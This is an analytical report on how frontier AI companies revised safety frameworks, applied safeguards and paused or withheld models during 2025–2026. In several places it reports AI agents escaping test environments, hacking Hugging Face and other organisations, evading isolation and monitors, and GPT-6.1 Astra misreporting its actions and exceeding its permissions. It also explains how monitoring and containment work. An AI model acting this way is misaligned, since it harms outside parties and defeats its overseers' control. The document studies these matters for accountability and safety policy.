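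Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement. If AI's help only offsets a slowdown elsewhere, progress may continue at its usual pace. The distinction is sensible, but it made the threshold harder to meet just as the company was getting close to it.

Anthropic soon acknowledged that it had reached the threshold, however, even if it had earlier wanted to avoid doing so. METR found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic warned in an amended share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and said in the next amendment, on 10 November, that it had done so, as Zinner reports.

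This admission is probably the best evidence against the view that Anthropic simply moves any threshold that would constrain it. But crossing a threshold is also easier to admit than it once was. Under the first four versions, Anthropic would have had to pause if it reached a threshold without adequate safeguards, whereas it now has to carry out a list of planned work.

In May, Anthropic made its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons easier to cross in one respect and harder in another. Until then, a model would cross it by significantly helping an expert team make weapons far more harmful than COVID-19. Now the weapons need only be as harmful as COVID-19, but the model must be able to stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists. A model that greatly helped an expert team but couldn't replace such a specialist could have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.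 Anthropic said the new wording better matched the danger it was worried about. In June, it made Mythos-class models generally available.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first framework, a trial version from December 2023, set a limit, though a vaguely worded one, on risk and not just on capability. It rated the risk left after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical, and allowed OpenAI to release only models rated medium or lower.

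In April 2025, a day before it released its o3 model, OpenAI replaced these ratings with capability thresholds. The same revision added OpenAI's rule on relaxing safeguards in response to a rival, which made part of its policy depend on competitors ten months before Anthropic's rewrite.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its framework again, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. This is the clearest case of a company revising its framework because something went wrong. The 2025 version required safeguards during development only at the highest threshold, but the agents did their damage during a test. If the new version extends strict safeguards to testing and training, OpenAI will have learned from the attack as a developer with a risk target should.

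Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The September changes mostly made it stricter. The company added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, and extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of its models. But Google DeepMind, like OpenAI, had already made its measures partly conditional on what rivals did, before GovAI worried that Anthropic's rewrite would give others an excuse to do so.

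### Learning, pressure or a new standard

Companies revised their frameworks partly because of what they learned. Anthropic found that fixed tests went out of date and that its early-warning threshold was hard to define, and both findings would have forced revisions even at a company with no commercial interests. But learning doesn't explain every change. OpenAI removed persuasion from its main list of dangers in April 2025, five months before Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own. Both companies were studying much the same technology, so at least one decision must have rested on something besides the evidence, such as a different view of what a safety framework is for.

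Anthropic now releases models so often that almost any revision to its framework would fall near a launch, so the timing of the changes that loosened it is only weak evidence of commercial pressure. Stronger evidence would be a change that let through a model the old rule would have stopped. The public documents don't show whether this happened with the 2025 change to the security standard or the 2026 change to the weapons threshold.

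The move to a relative standard best explains the biggest change, and it is the explanation Anthropic gives. A company under commercial pressure would probably give the same explanation, since it presents a looser rule as a duty to society. The relative standard and commercial pressure could both explain the change, because careless rivals are also the competitors that take customers from a company that pauses. The revised policy can't be a strict risk target, because a strict target wouldn't rise when a competitor became more reckless.

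Anthropic has since adopted some limits that don't depend on rivals, such as waiting 14 days before a new frontier model helps to improve its successors. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) finds this wait almost too inadequate for words. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that AI would reach the level that worries him after six more generations of Claude, in which case the waits would add 12 weeks in total.

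Amodei describes the wait and the other new measures as first steps that he hopes to formalise. Writing them into the framework would make them easier to enforce, but not permanent. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company doesn't have to publish the new version until the day it takes effect.

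## Safeguards switched on as a precaution

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models had, although it wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model required them. This was the company's first *safeguard activation*, a decision to apply the stronger safeguards that a framework ties to a capability threshold. The threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

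Anthropic had some evidence of danger. AI for Less Suffering quotes its account of a trial in which people with access to Opus 4 scored much higher on a biological planning exercise than people with only the internet, and made substantially fewer critical mistakes. The trial didn't establish whether the model helped enough for someone with basic scientific training to make and use a weapon.

Under its policy at the time, Anthropic had to apply the higher standard if a model reached the threshold, or if the company hadn't yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic described itself as acting "proactively", but because its tests were inconclusive, it had little choice under the policy unless it delayed the launch to do more testing.

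Anthropic added filters, which are separate AI systems that read questions and answers and block a narrow class of weapons information. It also put more than 100 security controls around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. One control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, so a thief would need a long time to copy such a large file. Anthropic described the extra computing the filters required as "moderate" and admitted that they might sometimes block legitimate questions. It exempted some users from the filters.

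None of this visibly delayed Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, hadn't needed the protections, but that the company prepared them because later models might. Early preparation is good practice, but when the safeguards are ready by launch day, outsiders can't tell whether the company would have waited for them.

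### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had already released several models that it treated as High, the lower of its framework's two thresholds. The first for biology was ChatGPT agent, in July 2025, and the first for cybersecurity was GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026. Seven months later it released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical.

The Astra decision also began with doubt. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out critical abilities. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of tests and the views of experts. By 1 September, OpenAI was no longer in doubt. *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that a suitably equipped Astra could discover new weaknesses in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without human direction. OpenAI released Astra two days later,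 according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

OpenAI released a model it believed was over its highest threshold, 27 days after its first public warning. In between, it isolated the model more strictly, encrypted saved copies and monitored the model's use of tools, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also paused some of its training for two weeks.

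Some of the burden fell on customers. OpenAI at first gave the advanced cybersecurity features only to a small group of testers. It warned everyone else that the safeguards might mistake ordinary work, even work unrelated to security, for an attack and slow, pause or stop it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If a company left an agent running overnight through OpenAI's programming interface, the safeguards could end the task before morning.

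In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing Astra's release because of the possible Critical rating. A company with a strict capability target would have kept to its date, so the delay is evidence against such a target. It isn't strong evidence, because the delay was at most a few weeks and OpenAI would presumably have spent some of that time on ordinary preparation.

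### A closer call on new weapons

Anthropic calls its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons CB-1, and its threshold for new ones CB-2. In June 2026 the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 treated the model as having crossed CB-1 but judged that it hadn't crossed CB-2. The company called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

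Anthropic had redefined CB-2 only two weeks earlier, and the new wording makes this verdict much easier to defend. The old test, which hugobowne's *CB Threat Models* reproduces, was whether a model could "significantly help" expert-backed teams. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 comes close to that, although the old test counted only weapons far worse than COVID-19. In August, Anthropic reported that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but still don't meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

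Anthropic reached the same verdict on the next version, Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR, which independently assessed the public evidence, points out that the verdict depends mostly on tests with human experts, and that fewer than ten may have taken part. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few experts, the verdict could change if one of them changed their mind.

On paper, Anthropic clearly became less cautious between 2025 and 2026. In 2025 it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it treated the model as if it had. In 2026 it was again unsure, this time about a more dangerous threshold, but decided that the model had not crossed it.

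Anthropic treated Mythos 5 more strictly than its verdict required. It gave the model, with the relevant safeguards lifted, only to a small number of trusted partners. The public got Fable 5, which has the same weights but stronger filters. When a filter detects a question about cybersecurity, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, so Fable 5 does about as well as that older model on cybersecurity tests. Admitting that Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2 would have committed Anthropic to little more than this, since its plan for that threshold is mainly to extend existing protections to more uses. But it would have drawn attention to how far Anthropic's security is below the level it recommends to the whole industry for such models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi complains that the company's protections against theft still don't aim to stop nation states.

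One of Fable 5's filters detects work on building frontier AI models and didn't depend on a weapons threshold. Anthropic included it because it worried about speeding up developers who might not have comparable safeguards. A company would have reason to do this if it cared about the total danger from AI, or if it only wanted to keep competitors from using its best model to catch up.

### Whether the safeguards reduced the danger

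A stronger safeguard doesn't necessarily mean lower residual risk, because the model behind it may be more dangerous. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cybersecurity requests in OpenAI's tests, against 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. If an answer from Astra were ten times as useful to an attacker (an invented figure), the danger would still have roughly doubled.

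OpenAI also tested whether Astra would break into forbidden systems when it struggled with a task. Astra kept to its assigned work, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach decoy systems in 56% of comparable tests. This result is more reassuring than the refusal rate because it shows what the model does when nobody has asked it to attack anything. But OpenAI ran the tests itself, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, when it badly needed a good result.

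Anthropic concluded that breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", after tests by its own staff and by outsiders including Britain's AI Security Institute. thezvi notes that the institute has been much better than Anthropic's other methods at finding new weaknesses in the weapons filters. A company that relied only on its own testers would probably have overestimated the strength of its filters.

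Anthropic (2026) described the malicious operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that included biological misuse. Only one involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. This is consistent with the extra safeguards working, but those models were new or open to few customers for much of the period, and a company can report only the misuse it notices.

In the worst known failure, the filters didn't cover the platforms on which contractors test and rate Anthropic's models. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first used the filters, until April 2026. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges on those platforms. Anthropic later had a model search all of the contractors' messages. Staff read the 62 flagged conversations that didn't come from its own teams or deliberate safety tests, and found no clear misuse.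 Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the real danger, but says the discovery makes it more likely that there are other gaps it doesn't know about.

Trammell's model includes a developer that holds its estimated risk steady while the true risk is higher, and Anthropic is a real example. For 11 months, the safeguards that were supposed to make it acceptable to release its models were only partly in place. In February 2026, while this gap was still open, Anthropic published a risk rating of "very low" without having considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. It now rates the risk at that time as "low".

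### The ratings in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic rates the risk that a misaligned model will contribute to a catastrophe. The ratings below come from *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), hugobowne's summary of the Mythos Preview documentation in *Section 2*, and Anthropic's own reports and system cards.

| When | Models | Misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
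| October 2025 | Those in use in summer 2025 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low (the summary first gave "low" by mistake) |
| August 2026 | All current models, including one for internal use only | Low |
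| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Low |

The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised the rating in August because models had recently misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The company thought its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low, but had become less certain of them. An AI-written review that Anthropic published with the report describes the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company". Anthropic was under no obvious pressure to choose the worse rating, so choosing it counts in favour of the company's honesty.

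The other two main ratings moved the same way. In February Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and didn't think it adequately supported that conclusion. By August Anthropic rated this risk as low, with less confidence than before, and also rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons as low. Axios reports that Anthropic was less sure of its assessment of the internal model partly because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

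All three ratings got worse within six months, and Anthropic kept releasing models. This is consistent with a limit of "low", but with a limit of "very low" it should have held back Mythos 5.1 until it could restore that rating. thezvi doubts that the words have strict definitions, and without such definitions nobody outside the company can tell which rating would stop a release. Another launch after a rating of "medium" would be much stronger evidence that the ratings don't constrain releases.

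For new biological weapons, the August report does include probabilities. According to thezvi, Anthropic puts the chance that any one capable group tries to make such a weapon, and the chance that it succeeds, at 1% to 10% each. It puts the chance that someone then uses the weapon or lets it escape at 5% to 20% a decade. The report gives 1 in 50 a decade as a high estimate of the total risk and mentions others as low as 1 in 20,000. If there are ten such groups, multiplying the three ranges gives almost exactly these totals.

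The high estimate is about 1 in 500 a year, for an event that Anthropic expects could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. That is about 200 times the upper line that ONR, the British nuclear regulator, sets for an accident with 100 deaths. However, ONR's line applies to a single site, while Anthropic's estimate covers the danger from every group in the world, and it isn't clear how much of that danger comes from Claude. thezvi considers even the high estimate too low. Still, people can now dispute each of the three numbers separately, which they couldn't do if the risk were only described as "low".

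### Absolute or marginal risk

According to thezvi, the August report covers both absolute and marginal risk. Its misalignment rating is based on absolute risk, because Anthropic defines misalignment risk as all the catastrophic harm expected from its misaligned models after safeguards are applied. A reckless release by a rival therefore wouldn't improve the rating.

Anthropic gives a different argument for continuing development. It acknowledges that it speeds up AI development elsewhere, because its research spreads, its success attracts investment and other developers train on its models' outputs. But it concludes that the benefits of its position at the frontier, such as its safety research, its support for some AI laws and the example it sets, outweigh the harm. Its February report also included a section on these benefits.

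Many of those benefits, such as setting a good example for other companies, exist only because others are building AI. So although Anthropic measures its risk in absolute terms, its reason for accepting the risk depends heavily on its rivals, much as the relative risk rule would predict. thezvi grants that the benefits are real but points out that Anthropic can't be objective about whether they outweigh the harm.

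### Whether thresholds bind

Every model described here reached customers except the internal model, which Anthropic has no plans to release. This doesn't show that thresholds never stop a release, because a study of safeguards on released models leaves out any model that was held back. Released models can show only whether a threshold changed when or how they shipped.

By that standard, the thresholds have had some effect on the companies' decisions. Anthropic accepted the drawbacks of filters on Opus 4 before it knew the filters were necessary. OpenAI withheld Astra's most striking new ability from most of its customers, including many who would have paid for it. If these companies regarded the thresholds as mere publicity, they could have decided each uncertain case in their own favour, and outsiders would have struggled to prove them wrong.

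What the companies paid shows only the least they would have paid. Suppose each week of delay cost OpenAI $100 million (an invented figure). Even if the threshold caused the entire delay of almost four weeks, we would learn that OpenAI was willing to give up nearly $400 million, but not whether it would give up $10 billion. The company also had other reasons to be careful, since customers and courts would blame it if attackers used Astra to shut down a hospital.

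It also matters that usable safeguards already existed. A filter can usually distinguish a question about pathogens from one about tax, so a company can block the first and still sell answers to the second. Nobody has a comparable filter for a model that hides its objectives, or for AI research that advances faster than people can check it. When a model reaches the threshold for automated research, Anthropic's framework mainly calls for a list of planned work. So far, the thresholds have had the most effect on how models are released, in areas where the company could add protection and still sell nearly all of the model's other uses.

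thezvi takes the thresholds "seriously" but no longer literally. If a model crossed one in a way that seemed harmless, he would expect the company to change the threshold or find a reason to ignore it. If a model was obviously dangerous but technically below the line, he would expect the company to treat it as if it had crossed. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions about releases. But he wants them to honour a threshold even when doing so seems pointless, because the original idea was to decide in advance, before a launch gave anyone a reason to rationalise.

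His description fits Fable 5 well, since Anthropic judged the model to be below CB-2 and protected it heavily anyway. A company that followed its rules to the letter might have done less. The drawback is that the standard then depends on the judgement of whoever is in charge at the time. They may apply the same private limit on risk at every launch or a different one each time, and the published threshold would be the same either way.

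## Pauses, delays and withheld releases

Filters and restricted access changed how customers could use Opus 4 and Astra, but the companies still released both models. A decision to stop is better evidence of a limit on risk, because the company gives something up and puts an upper bound on the risk it will accept. Anthropic and OpenAI made several such decisions in 2026.

All but one of the cases in the table came after July. That month, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic disclosed days later that three of its models had hacked three organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in early August, according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

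The table refers to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns from a huge amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and the developer rewards good results.

| What was affected | Who decided | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, February to June | Anthropic | It could find and combine software weaknesses on its own | General release | Use by selected partners from April | About four months | In effect, stronger filters on the public version |
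| Astra research, from 7 August | OpenAI | Tests could not rule out critical hacking ability | Work that missed stricter security requirements | Work that met them | Varied; much was still waiting on 18 August | A move to more secure systems |
| Models meant for release, announced 18 August | OpenAI | The Hugging Face attack and the Astra tests | Reinforcement learning | Other research and customer products | Two weeks | Safer research systems and wider monitoring |
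| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | OpenAI | The same | The run | Smaller runs and tests | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| The most capable models, September | OpenAI | A research model reached the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use | Security tests by teams of AI agents | 11 days | Repairs, better monitoring and better shutdown systems |
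| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI | It was less honest than GPT-6 Astra and overstepped its permissions more | Release | Plans for more training from the same base model | Permanent for this version | None for this version |
| Next Claude model, November | Anthropic | A decision to require a higher standard | Pretraining | Smaller research projects and product releases | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with security and alignment |
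| Some newer Claude models, November | Anthropic | Weak detection of misuse | General release | Sales of existing models | Still in force on 30 November | Better detection of misuse |

Anthropic held Mythos back for four months, while OpenAI's two general halts to training lasted two weeks and 11 days respectively. A company that delays a release loses sales, but it can still use the model to write code and run experiments. Halting training also delays later models. This pattern is what one would expect if companies were more willing to give up revenue for safety than to give up their place at the frontier.

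Anthropic may have lost both by delaying Mythos, since Amodei thinks the delay probably used up a significant part of the company's lead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that he said so only months later, in a defensive post, but no other entry in the table includes a comparable sacrifice.

OpenAI also accepted a loss of computing power that outlasts its pauses. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at roughly 20% of that used by the work it monitors. With the same total computing power, OpenAI can therefore do about 17% less of that work. If all its work needed this monitoring, OpenAI would lose as much in a year as in a two-month shutdown. Only part of its work does, but the loss recurs every year.

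### Measured danger or bad publicity

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI says it immediately stopped its frontier models from doing research work in which they could run code or reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could resume. The attack was both dangerous and embarrassing, and a company that cared only about its reputation might well have done the same, so this response is weak evidence of whether OpenAI was reacting to the danger or the embarrassment.

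The August halt to Astra work is more informative. OpenAI found the concern in its own tests and disclosed it almost immediately. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only at the highest threshold, but the company applied them before it was sure Astra had crossed that threshold. So a written threshold did stop some work inside a company.

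But OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to look careful that week. *OpenAI tightens controls* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office, says the decision came during a wave of incidents at several companies, as American lawmakers stepped up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. If Astra had then attacked somebody, OpenAI would have struggled to explain why it had ignored its own tests.

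In September OpenAI again found the problem itself. Its monitoring system flagged the model's escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI paused around 20 September and announced the pause the following week, so it acted before any public outcry about this particular escape.

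The September escape did far less harm than the July attack, yet OpenAI's response was similar in size. Two months of criticism may have made the company more nervous. But a company with a risk target could also have responded this way, because an escape after the repairs is evidence that they didn't work, and that can sharply raise the estimated danger even if the escape does no damage.

Internal tests also led OpenAI to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes the interview and praises OpenAI for being open about the decision.

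Those faults would also annoy customers. On CNBC, Altman called the decision part of the "normal course" of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. OpenAI gave up little by dropping the model, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and performed better on these tests. An equally misaligned model that was much more capable than anything on sale would have been a harder test of the company's limit.

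No scandal prompted Anthropic's training delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had at the time. One reader replied that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

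Tech Trenches suggests a different motive, publicity. Amodei publicised the delay in an essay 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and the shares rose about 7% that morning. The post concedes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the essay. It also notes that Anthropic's prospectus had already listed the delay among its risks in October. That makes publicity a less likely motive, because the company was telling prospective investors that safety work might slow it down and cost it revenue.

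We know about these decisions only because the companies announced them. If they publicise the pauses that make them look responsible and keep quiet about those that reveal an embarrassing weakness, pauses will seem to reflect good judgement more often than they do.

### What allowed work to restart

A company with a risk target should end a pause when the danger returns to its usual level, however long that takes. If the company is mainly waiting for criticism to fade, a fixed period is enough.

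OpenAI restarted its work in stages, which suggests that it was applying some standard rather than simply waiting two weeks. On 18 August a significant number of Astra projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. Mia Glaese, who leads that work, said "we are very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast. On 1 September, after the largest run had restarted, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

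But OpenAI wrote the new requirements during the pause and judged for itself when it had met them. It had said it wanted more evidence of alignment before starting the largest run. When it started that run ten days later, it said only that the new safety and security requirements were in place, so outsiders can't tell from that statement how much evidence it considered enough.

About three weeks after that restart, a research model reached the internet during training. The August requirements had failed to contain every model, but the monitoring they introduced caught the escape quickly. In July, OpenAI hadn't been monitoring every run that used tools. Business Today reports that when OpenAI later replayed the Hugging Face attack through the new monitoring system, the system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point where the agents broke in.

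OpenAI then changed its approach. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline training environments and a large effort to break out of them. The company's agents escaped from several kinds of isolation and found ways to communicate between tasks meant to be separate. After repairs, OpenAI restarted training. According to The Tribune, it said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is closer to a standard than anything OpenAI published in August, but it allows routes that take more effort to exploit, and a more capable model will be able to trivially exploit more routes.

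Anthropic's delay is even harder to check. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. The author still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough, so outsiders can't tell whether a delay ended because the company met its standard or because a rival was catching up.

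### Whether rivals did the same

Companies with the same risk target should act alike when they face the same danger, but OpenAI and Anthropic didn't appear to in August. Britain's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI models during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the rest involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. Yet it was OpenAI that announced a pause. Anthropic said on 14 August that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

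Anthropic and Meta differed less than they seemed to, since both held something back. On 31 August Anthropic announced, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In September Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat, although he implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

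Three developers whose models had attacked outsiders each stopped or delayed something different. They may have had different weaknesses, since a company whose models escaped through a badly configured test should fix its tests, while one with poor isolation throughout its research systems has to stop more work. They could equally have had different attitudes to risk, and the public record doesn't contain enough evidence to tell which.

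Later in the year, Anthropic and Google responded differently to the same danger, AI's growing role in building its successors. Amodei gave it as a main reason to slow down. Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that his company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker. Yet Google kept releasing Gemini 4 models while Anthropic was holding back its next training run. If both companies saw the same signs, either they have different limits or at least one of them isn't acting on a risk target.

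None of this fits a strict relative risk rule very well. OpenAI stopped training in September even though its rivals hadn't agreed to stop and their progress would have made its own contribution to the danger smaller. But rivals seemed to influence how long it would wait. Axios reported that on the day OpenAI announced its August pause, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters about an "incredible feeling of urgency" to advance and to prepare for the same kind of development outside the company.

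After OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic respond by holding back new versions of its larger models until about the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or somebody else caught up. He argued that Anthropic was far enough ahead to wait. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. By then Google had begun to release its Gemini 4 models, so Anthropic may have thought its lead was shrinking. OpenAI's restraint didn't produce the kind of mutual slowdown that Amodei and Altman had both said they wanted.

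### Whether progress slowed

The pauses did not visibly interrupt new model releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, despite the August halts. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and the next Fable and Mythos models seven weeks later. thezvi thought OpenAI would lose little by skipping GPT-6.1, because models were already arriving too fast.

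Release dates are a poor measure of the effect, though. A model released in September had probably finished most of its training before the pauses began, so any slowdown would appear in later releases. Anthropic's delay from November to January can affect only models released after it.

Altman wrote in September that pacing doesn't mean stopping, but that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be". It is hard to test whether a company meets this standard, because nobody can observe how fast development could have been. Suppose AI tools let a company do in four months what used to take six. If the company then adds a six-week delay, the work takes about five and a half months. The company has slowed down by Altman's standard, but its models are still improving faster than before.

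The pauses rule out a capability target pursued without regard to danger. Even a few weeks matter to a company that cares only about meeting its target date, and OpenAI gave up an entire release. The pauses are still compatible with a target that is years away, since a company can lose two months out of 24 and make up the time later. Such a company would probably choose short stops for repairs, and most of the stops in the table fit that description.

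Altman's explanation of the August pause comes closer to describing a risk target. He wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if it felt that capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". In Trammell's model, the chance of catastrophe depends only on capability divided by safety work, so a company would hold its risk steady if it never let capability grow faster than safety work. Altman described that policy, or one very like it. He didn't say what ratio OpenAI considers safe, so the company could keep its word even if its risk was very high to begin with.

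### Safety cases before training

On 28 September, during its pause, OpenAI proposed a rule that could supply the missing standard. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that "structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, the documentation would amount to a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Nuclear and aviation engineers have long used safety cases.

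OpenAI's proposal would require people who want to continue training to first explain why it is safe, so a missing or inconclusive test would count against them. Under the usual approach, a capability threshold, training continues unless a test finds something alarming.

卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how this would work. The team responsible for a training run writes a case explaining how it discourages bad behaviour and how it contains and monitors the model. Someone from another team then looks for holes in the argument, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent, to which the first team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run.

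The rules also apply during training. A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI should also have a plan to pause every affected run immediately if somebody discovers a flaw that could invalidate the case, such as a new security weakness. Developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds at which this blocks the run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

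The vetoes could greatly reduce the risk the company accepts. Suppose three reviewers agree on the danger of a run but would accept at most a 1%, 5% and 20% chance of disaster. A majority would approve any run with a risk of up to 5%, but giving each reviewer a veto would lower the limit to 1%. If the reviewers also disagree about the danger, vetoes give more weight to the most pessimistic estimate. This is a much stronger check than the arrangement in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which has safety advisers give their views but leaves final decisions to the company's leadership.

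Whether the result would be a risk target depends on what the reviewers mean by safe. A safety case has to show that a system is safe enough, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) equates with not posing "unacceptable risk". The method organises the argument but doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk, which ONR's figures help to do in the nuclear industry. OpenAI's guidelines, as 卜 and The Indian Express describe them, include deadlines for alerts and levels that block a run, but no acceptable probability of catastrophe.

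If OpenAI did adopt such a limit and held to it, the safety case would at first set only a ceiling, and a company could stay well below it. But a company that always trained the most capable model the ceiling allowed would behave just as if it had a risk target.

Even then, the limit would cover only part of the risk. The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, not to employees' or customers' use of the finished model. They also set the limit for each run separately, so a company that trained more often would take more risk each year even if every run passed review.

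An honest safety case may be impossible for a model that nobody fully understands. OpenAI partly concedes this, calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" and saying that they are harder to write for AI than for aircraft or nuclear plants because of how new abilities emerge. A strict reviewer would conclude that frontier training should stop until the science improves, while a lenient one would accept the best available argument and so reduce the requirement to a formality. The dissenting report is a sensible protection against such leniency, provided that whoever writes it can delay a run without damaging their career.

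OpenAI also wants the senior leader in charge of a run to be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and wants safety to count in performance reviews. This gives the leader a reason to be careful, but also a reason to classify an awkward incident as minor. That second incentive is one argument for letting the board's safety committee and outside auditors check the evidence.

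thezvi doubted whether the scheme would be enough, but thought that it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into effect when it published them, and it restarted its own frontier training three days later. The Tribune's account of the restart mentions security tests, repairs and improvements to monitoring and shutdown systems. Those correspond to the containment and monitoring parts of a safety case, but not to the part about whether the model itself behaves well.

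## Deadlines and computing commitments

In October 2025, OpenAI gave March 2028 as its date for an automated AI researcher. It announced a pause in some of its training on 18 August 2026, and less than three weeks later said it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by the same date. Between the two statements, its agents had attacked Hugging Face and it had rated a model Critical for the first time. A company with a capability target keeps its date when the measured danger rises, so the unchanged date is some of the best evidence that OpenAI has such a target.

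### Goals and forecasts

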